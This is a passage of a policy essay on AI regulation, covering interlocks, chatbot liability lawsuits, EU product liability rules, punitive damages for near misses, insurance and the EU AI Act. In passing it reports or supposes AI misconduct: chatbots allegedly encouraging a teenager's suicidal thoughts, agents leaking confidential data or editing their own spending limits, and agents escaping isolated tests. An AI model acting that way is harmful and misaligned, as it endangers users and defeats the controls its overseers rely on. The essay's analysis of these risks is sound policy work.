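Interlocks can also protect against losses caused entirely by software. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost control of the program that sent its orders to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Customer orders reaching that server activated a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function should have stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the code that counted shares and never retested the rest of the function.

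In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and about $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short. Closing them cost it over $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old function there too.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but nothing connected that limit to the software sending the orders. If the positions had grown at an even pace, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight's monitoring tool relied on a person to notice problems, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

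The SEC had already required a better safeguard in its market access rule, adopted in 2010. Before an order reaches the market, a broker's controls must reject it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, exceeds price or size limits, or appears to be a duplicate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). These checks do not depend on knowing which bug produced the order.

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. This stops a customer from loosening them, but it does not by itself make them independent of the broker's own software. Knight checked orders before they reached the faulty program, but it had no adequate check on the orders that program sent out.

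Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to SEC (2013). Its compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but had not considered what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned. The rule describes a sensible interlock, but someone still needed to test whether Knight's controls provided it.

### Interlocks for a general-purpose agent

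An interlock works only if someone can describe the dangerous state in advance and a device can block the action that leads to it. The Therac-25's turntable had three proper positions, and a broker's exposure is an amount of money, so in both cases the dangerous state can be described in advance. An interlock is harder to build for a general-purpose agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks.

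Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email, files and payment card and tells it to negotiate with suppliers. Software can easily block a second $50,000 payment for the same invoice. It is much harder to stop the agent from emailing a supplier the company's confidential price list, because that uses the same "send" command as an ordinary order. A second language model could read each message first, but if it resembles the agent, it may make the same mistakes.

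Harm can also build up through steps that each look ordinary. Many of Knight's trades would have looked normal on their own, but their value could be added up and compared with a limit. A regulator has no comparable total for a series of messages that gradually persuade a lonely person to stop taking medicine.

Supporters of use-based regulation can reply that the law can limit what an agent may do in a particular job without foreseeing every harm. A bank could enforce a daily spending cap on any agent that uses a customer's account. A hospital could let its agent read prescriptions but not change them, and a landlord's agent could need a person's approval before sending an eviction notice. These limits would work whatever caused the agent's mistake, much like the circuit that shut off the Therac-25 after one abnormal pulse. They must be outside the agent's control, because a spending cap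 would not constrain an agent that could edit it.

I would trust human approval less than the other two.

The Tyler operator pressed the key to resume because stops were usually harmless, and the Tempe operator was watching a video. An employee who approves 300 of an AI agent's requests a day may pay just as little attention. Approval probably works better when requests are rare, the action is hard to undo, and the employee sees the underlying documents as well as the agent's summary. After the Tempe crash, Uber restored the second operator, installed a camera system that chimes when the operator looks away, and limited each operator to four hours in the driver's seat per shift.

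All these limits also make an agent less useful, so companies will be tempted to loosen them. Uber held back emergency braking because of false alarms, and a company whose agent keeps stopping for approval may decide to let it continue by default. Inspectors can check for that at a bank or hospital, but they can't do much about someone who downloads a model and runs it without limits, although a bank can still block a suspicious payment. That gap is one reason some legislators have also sought shutdown requirements for the developers of the largest models.

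## Lawsuits over chatbots and what liability can deter

Liability law, unlike an interlock, does not require anyone to describe the danger beforehand. After an injury, a judge or jury looks at what happened and decides whether the company should pay, even if no legislator imagined that use of the product. This suits chatbots, which the same person may use for homework, tax advice and companionship in one afternoon. The prospect of paying should also make companies more careful before anyone gets hurt, though how much depends on whether injured people can win and how much the company can pay.

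### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, many based on fiction. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that her son had become dependent on characters that posed as real people, including a romantic partner, and that the company had offered them to minors without adequate safeguards. The founders had worked on chatbot technology at Google before starting the company, and Google later rehired them, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026).

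Garcia's claims included negligence, wrongful death and strict liability for a defective product. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' words. In 1991 a federal appeals court had rejected a product liability claim over *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, after readers who relied on the book ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. A chatbot expresses ideas, as a book does, but people also use it as a tool, as pilots use charts.

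In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, let most of Garcia's case proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech, because the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, so the First Amendment defense could have returned later in the case.

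Conway's distinction between design and ideas would have been hard to apply at trial, because a chatbot that developers train to be affectionate expresses that affection in words. A character's declaration of love is both a result of the design and the expression that Garcia objected to.

Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury. The court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The companies also agreed in principle to settle several similar suits. Conway's ruling is therefore one trial judge's decision that a claim could go forward, and other courts don't have to follow it.

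### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. They also allege that OpenAI had technology that cuts off users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

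The family originally sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In October 2025 they amended the suit to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards on self-harm in the months before Adam's death. TIME (2025) reported that this changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. To win on the new theory, they must prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

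OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied causing it. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

Raine is now one of many such cases. In February 2026 a California court ordered 12 suits against OpenAI to be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December 1 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. Microsoft is also a defendant in the coordinated litigation. Plaintiffs' lawyers told Schulman in July to expect 50 or more suits, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge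 maps path forward* (2026).

Courts have not settled whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability, while the families argue that choices such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety are product defects (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)).

Losing that argument would weaken the families' cases but might not end them. In California's coordinated suits against social media companies, a judge threw out the product liability claims in 2023 but let a negligence claim proceed against every defendant, as the same court recounted in *Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike* (2024). Those companies also relied heavily on Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for content other people provide. OpenAI would have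 more trouble using it, because its own model writes ChatGPT's replies.

Both companies changed their products after families sued. OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines filed and introduced parental controls a month later. Character Technologies stopped letting minors hold open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the companies also faced bad publicity, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and Senate testimony from both families, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from fear of paying damages.

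### What a claimant has to prove

In a strict liability case, the claimant must show that the product was defective. California courts can ask whether it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Both tests are hard to apply to a chatbot. Consumers have no settled expectation of how one should answer a person in despair. Weighing risks against benefits is difficult because the same model that talks to a suicidal teenager also helps a novelist write about grief and a nurse look up warning signs. Training it to refuse the whole subject would make it less useful to all of them, including some people in distress who have nobody else to talk to.

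The families' lawyers have therefore focused on features that OpenAI could change without retraining the model to avoid a subject, such as whether the software ends a conversation after repeated signs of danger. The allegation about copyrighted material helps them because, if OpenAI could already block some requests, it cannot easily claim that a safer design was impossible. The company could still argue that cutting off someone in crisis is the wrong response.

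In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the company took too little care. Courts usually compare its conduct with what a sensible company would have done, but AI developers have no long-established practice to use as a standard. Internal records can provide evidence instead. Families of people killed or injured in a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI for failing to tell the authorities about the shooter, whose account it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). Later suits allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to report the shooter, which OpenAI disputes (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). If the families can prove this, they won't need an expert to establish what a sensible company would have noticed.

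They will still need to show that OpenAI owed a duty to people who never used ChatGPT. Since 1976, California has required therapists to protect the identifiable targets of a patient's threats, but a chatbot company has millions of users and is not licensed to practice therapy. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no obligation to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A broad duty to report would also lead companies to read more private conversations and send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

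Causation may be the hardest part. A claimant in California has to show that the defect or carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm, though it need not be the only one. Evidence that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT therefore doesn't defeat his parents' case by itself, but someone must still judge what he would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which came to about 1.2 million people out of 800 million. Many of them would have been in crisis anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some and harmed others. Even if its average effect were measured perfectly, a jury could not determine from that how it affected Adam.

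The claimant has an unusually complete record because the conversations are in writing, so a jury can read what the chatbot told someone. The Workday plaintiffs can show less about the software that may have scored them. The claimant will find it harder to show how a different design would have replied, since a model can answer the same message differently each time.

Damage is easy to prove when someone has died, but harder to prove when a chatbot gives bad tax advice or worsens a delusion, and product liability law in the United States generally does not compensate people who only lost money. State attorneys general can avoid some of these problems because consumer protection laws generally let a state seek penalties for a deceptive claim without proving that it caused any particular death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys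 general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe. Their examples include suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. However, the penalties go to the state, and a developer that made fewer safety claims might owe nothing.

### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union has settled by legislation some questions still before American courts. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or on the company's servers, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would not work there. Liability is strict, and it extends to a business that puts its own brand on an agent someone else built, as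 ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. Free open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product.

Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Suppose parents in Germany sue over a chatbot released in 2027. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

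The developer might instead hand over 40,000 pages of test results that the parents cannot interpret. If technical complexity makes their case excessively difficult to prove, they need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The parents must still show that likelihood, and in a case like Raine's both sides could reasonably argue over it.

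Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so a publisher is not strictly liable for the contents of an e-book. Developers will probably argue that a harmful chatbot reply is also information, and European judges may distinguish design from ideas, as Conway did. The directive also lets developers in most countries escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defense could help developers whose systems behave in ways they did not expect.

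The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. If a bank's AI agent makes a foolish purchase for a customer, the customer cannot recover the money under the directive. ActuIA notes that JPMorgan makes customers bear such losses.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

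A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, including discrimination claims. A rejected job applicant, for example, could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk hiring tool. If the applicant proved that the company had breached a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the tool's output.

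The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it did not expect the Parliament and the member states to agree. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the withdrawal was also part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

The Parliament debated the withdrawal again in October 2026. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake", and the Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, of the center-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the AI Act mainly lets regulators stop and fine companies, and it gives an injured person no right to compensation, so it is a poor substitute for liability rules.

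Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development. The product rules exempt a company that has not yet put the product on the market, so if a model escapes during a test and damages someone's computer, the victim would have to rely on national negligence law. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), recent incidents with AI agents have sharpened the European debate over harm before commercial release. Stanciuc reports that Altman has floated liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A narrow rule may therefore be possible even if a general one fails.

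### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people, states and the US attorney general sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would void contract terms that waive a developer's liability, and it would let states keep stronger protections.

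The bill would therefore settle the dispute over products and services that Schulman faces. Congress cannot override the Constitution, so the First Amendment question would remain, and claimants would still have to prove causation. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027, and Durbin is retiring. A new version would also conflict with the White House's recommendation that developers not be liable when third parties break the law with their systems.

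### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

OpenAI could pay damages to the Raine family. Their difficulty is proving the case. For a catastrophe the positions are reversed: proof might be easy, but no developer could pay for the damage. The legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company expects to pay:

**chance of harm × (the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)**

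Suppose a company worth $10 billion is about to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so it expects to pay at most 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million. Other people bear the remaining 99 percent of the expected harm.

Now suppose a safeguard would halve the risk. It would be worth $5 billion to society but only $50 million to the company, so a company that cared only about its own costs would refuse to spend $1 billion on it. Forcing the company to carry insurance would help, but only up to the size of the policy:

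| Situation | Most that victims can collect | What halving the risk saves the company |
|---|---|---|
| Company could pay for all the harm | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
| Company has $10 billion | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Company has $10 billion and must carry $50 billion of insurance, priced by risk | $60 billion | $300 million |

The leading developers are worth far more than $10 billion, which narrows the gap for them. However, much of their value is profit that investors expect, and a catastrophe could wipe that out before any court collected damages. Employees and executives may also take more care than this arithmetic implies, since they would not want to cause a disaster even if they never had to pay for it. But that extra care would come from conscience rather than liability. And if the disaster killed most people, there would be nobody to sue and no court to hear the case. These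 are good reasons to want some limits before release for the gravest risks, even for people who otherwise prefer to compensate harm after it happens.

### Strict liability and damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes several changes to tort law. One is to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. Under negligence, a court asks whether the company skipped a particular precaution, such as one more test, but rarely whether it should have released the system at all. Under strict liability, victims would not have to identify a missing precaution that even the developer may not have known about.

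For very large harms, though, strict liability can give a company less reason to take a known precaution than negligence does. In the example above, the safeguard saves the company $50 million under strict liability, because the company would still have to pay for the half of the risk that remains. Under negligence, if a court would require only that safeguard, installing it saves the company the full expected payment of $100 million. A safeguard that costs $80 million would therefore be worth buying only under negligence. Negligence loses this advantage if courts cannot tell which safeguards a careful developer needs, as is often the case with new technology.

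Strict liability could also discourage useful products, since a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but collect only part of the benefit. Jeremy Howard has warned that only big businesses could bear such liability, a concern that applies especially to people who publish model weights.

Weil's more original proposal concerns near misses. Courts would award punitive damages when a system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, even if the developer was not malicious or reckless. In this way the company would pay in advance for the disaster that it could never pay for afterward. The size of the award might work like this:

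**punitive damages = expected harm that victims could never collect ÷ chance of a near miss**

The same company might instead have a 0.01 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. Victims could not collect $990 billion of that, so the expected uncollectable harm is $99 million. If the system also has a 10 percent chance of causing a $20 million accident through the same flaw, the punitive award for that accident should be $990 million. The company can afford this award and has a strong reason to fix the flaw.

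At the original 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the same formula gives $99 billion, ten times what the company is worth. The proposal therefore works best when small accidents are much more common than large ones, and fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe. A developer might also fix only the immediate cause of a small accident, or hide near misses from the people who could sue over them.

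Courts would also find it difficult to apply. A judge or jury would have to estimate the probability of something that did not happen, and experts disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Lowering the estimate from 0.01 percent to 0.001 percent would reduce the award from $990 million to $99 million.

Most states also allow punitive damages only for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness, so legislatures would probably have to change the law. The Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the award in this example is almost 50 times. But in 1993 the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. Weil's argument is similar, but the Court has since become stricter and barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people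 outside the lawsuit. California's suit over OpenAI agents that broke out of a test involves something close to a near miss.

### What insurers will cover

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that might have to pay $50 billion has a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and to charge less for good ones. The nuclear industry is a partial precedent. American law requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion. In return, the law caps the operators' liability at that amount, so the public still carries the risk of a larger disaster.

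Insurers have begun moving to limit their coverage of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer can add them to an ordinary business liability policy and refuse to pay for injuries or damage arising from the technology. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for several kinds of professional and management liability policies. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website could therefore lose protection it assumed it had.

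The insurers worry partly about many claims arriving at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and set aside roughly $100 million. If all the customers use the same model and any loss would come from a flaw that would hit them all, the insurer has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion. The average cost is the same in both cases, but a $10 billion bill could bankrupt the insurer.

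Some insurers see a business opportunity in the gap. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The insurer can measure that performance, for example by tracking a customer service bot's error rate. A policy for a general-purpose model is much harder to price, because the model has no single task to test and there is no history of catastrophic losses from which to calculate a premium.

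If a legislature required developers to carry $50 billion of insurance now, they might be unable to buy it. The requirement would then act as a ban on release. Some supporters of containment would welcome that, but a legislature that wants a ban should probably debate it as one. A smaller requirement would be easier to meet and would at least cover ordinary injuries. In California and some other states, it would not cover the punitive damages Weil proposes, because those states forbid insurers to pay them.

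## The EU AI Act, which regulates both uses and models

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, tries to prevent injuries, whereas liability rules compensate people after them. It is the one major law that regulates both the uses of AI and the most capable models. In July 2026, the EU postponed most of the duties on sensitive uses six days before they were due to start, but the duties on models became enforceable on schedule.

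### Banned and high-risk uses

The Act bans some uses outright, including social scoring, predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, and building facial recognition databases by scraping photos from the internet (Fry, 2025, *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*).

Two more bans took effect on December 2, 2026, covering AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans regulate design as well as use, because a general image generator can break them even if its maker never intended such images. It does so if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and the maker lacks reasonable safeguards.

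Below the bans, the Act lists "high-risk" uses in an annex, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces. The list covers hiring, credit, education, policing, migration, the courts and several other areas. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Most other systems face only transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, or no duties at all.

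### A CV-screening product

Suppose a French company sells software that compares CVs with a job description and shows the recruiter the five best candidates. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies this tool as high-risk even if the recruiter can overrule it, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. Tools that only file the contents of CVs in a searchable database or schedule interviews are exempt. But a system with a use on the Act's high-risk list is always high-risk if it profiles people, according to the Slovenian regulator's guide, AKOS's *High-risk AI systems*. The vendor therefore has fewer ways to avoid the Act's rules than employers have to avoid New York's audit law. The Act also covers software that chooses who sees a job advertisement, which Colorado's law excludes.

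Before selling the tool, the vendor must set up a process for finding and reducing risks throughout the tool's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must check its data for bias, write technical documentation, make the tool keep logs, and design it so that a person can supervise and overrule it. The vendor must then assess whether the tool meets these requirements, sign a declaration that it does, and register it in an EU database.

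For a hiring tool, the vendor makes that assessment itself. The EU's duties are much more extensive than New York's audits, but they require less outside checking before the sale. The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so a vendor that finds a ratio of 0.75 has to judge whether it has done enough.

The vendor may at least collect the data it needs to check for bias, which many New York auditors and American lenders lack. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterward. The amendment extended this permission to employers that use high-risk tools, but it does not require them to look for bias.

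The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers' representatives and applicants that it uses the tool. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the software's role and the main reasons for the decision. Colorado's law might not require employers to give those reasons.

If the vendor built its tool on another company's language model, the two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the model's supplier will provide. If an employer instead sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants, the employer takes on the vendor's duties. The chatbot's maker must then share its documentation and the system's known failures, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. As in Colorado, a sentence in the terms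 of use may be enough to exempt the maker from sharing this information.

The best-known estimate of the cost of compliance comes from a 2021 study for the Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies. Its researchers split the duties into tasks, estimated the hours for each, and multiplied them by an average wage of €32 an hour. For a product that cost €170,000 to develop, the total was €29,277, or about 17 percent of the development cost. A company without a quality management system would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, which could be a serious burden for a small vendor.

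The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used these figures to predict that it would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The study's researchers objected that only about a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, and that many companies already do some of the required work. Both estimates predate the Act's final text and ChatGPT, so neither is a good guide to costs today.

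### The rules for models

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced capabilities that could spread widely through society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A common approximation for language models is:

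**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text**

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

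In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado shares Ball and Ramakrishnan's doubts about compute thresholds and adds that a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, which gives it much of the large model's ability with far less compute. But the Act is more flexible than a fixed threshold. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold.

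Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a developer of a model with systemic risk has four further duties. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

These duties are vague, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

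That chapter names four risks every signatory must consider: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each company defines levels of risk in advance and decides which are acceptable. It then tests the model, usually with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report by the time of release. The company has promised not to proceed until it has reduced any unacceptable risk. After release, it must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of the model's weights, within five days.

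Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million.

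### How much of this is containment

Most of these duties are risk management, in which the company looks for dangers, estimates them and tries to reduce them. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Fry objects that some AI technologies involve uncertainty so deep that nobody can calculate either.

That objection applies more to models than to the CV tool. Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators can test a tool built for one task against known outcomes, and other evaluators can repeat the test. Evaluators test a general-purpose model for broad abilities instead, often with multiple-choice questions, and may learn little from the results about how it performs in real work. The developer has even less evidence for estimating the probability of loss of control, because there are few past cases.

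Some of the duties amount to containment. Protecting the weights makes them harder to steal, and the promise not to proceed can keep a dangerous model off the market. A recall can end access to a model that runs on the developer's servers, but not to downloaded copies. However, no company needs the Commission's approval to train or release a model, and each signatory largely sets its own standard for acceptable risk.

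The Act also does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. If a company keeps a model in-house, the duties still apply when its internal use is essential to a service for customers or affects people's rights in the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It is less clear how the Act applies if an unreleased model escapes a test that was supposed to be isolated, which is a serious gap for anyone who hopes the Act will contain advanced systems.

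### How models entered a law about uses

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so a model with no particular purpose did not fit any category. In December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the EU's member states proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, voting for separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

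OpenAI had already lobbied against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which TIME magazine later published, it argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models. They wanted to regulate applications instead and let model developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both had lobbied against the rules.

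Some of the strongest support for model rules came from people working on discrimination and accountability. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and more than 50 experts, including the AI bias researcher Timnit Gebru, urged the EU to cover general-purpose AI. They feared that big developers would otherwise push responsibility onto their customers, who could not see how the models worked. They were concerned about harms in ordinary settings, but thought use-based rules would fail without duties on developers.

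Negotiators reached a deal on December 9, 2023. It set binding rules for models, with the strictest reserved for those with systemic risk. As a concession to opponents of binding rules, it made a code of practice the main way to comply.

### The digital omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of the digital omnibus, a package to simplify digital law. The final regulation took effect on July 27, 2026.

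| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for hiring, credit and other listed uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Bans on systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
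| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, enforceable a year later | Unchanged |

The EU postponed the duties that require the most work before a sale, but it kept the existing bans and added new ones, so it did not retreat from use-based rules in general.

The delay may last much longer for some products. The high-risk duties will not apply to a system already on the market on the new date unless its design changes significantly. If the French vendor sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without a conformity assessment. Many vendors will eventually lose this exemption because software changes often, but the exemption still gives them a reason to rush products out and then avoid improving them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

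More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions had opposed the wider omnibus before the Commission published it, calling it the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Business groups mostly welcomed the extra time, and some wanted deeper cuts. Each side got something in the negotiations. The Commission had wanted to drop the requirement that companies register listed systems they judged exempt from the high-risk duties, but the final text kept a simpler form of registration. Machinery makers won an exemption from most of the Act and are instead covered by their own industry's safety law.

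### Why the EU delayed the duties on uses

The official reason is that Europe wasn't ready. A vendor that follows official technical standards can presume it complies with the Act, but the standards bodies had not finished writing them. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

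This explains why starting in August 2026 would have gone badly. It does not fully explain why the EU treated uses and models differently, because models had no official standard either. The EU gave model developers the Code of Practice as a temporary substitute, and it could have written a similar code for hiring tools. The Commission finished its guidelines for models in July 2025, but its guidelines on which uses are high-risk missed their February 2026 deadline. Work on models may have taken some of the Commission's attention away from uses. But the standards bodies and national regulators are separate from the AI Office, so work on models can't have caused most of the delay.

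Another explanation is the number of companies involved. The heaviest model duties fall on a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, which one office in Brussels can supervise. The duties on uses fall on thousands of vendors, employers and banks across 27 countries, many of which do not know whether the duties apply to them. When the German initiative appliedAI examined 106 business AI systems in 2023, it classed 18 percent as high-risk and could not classify another 40 percent.

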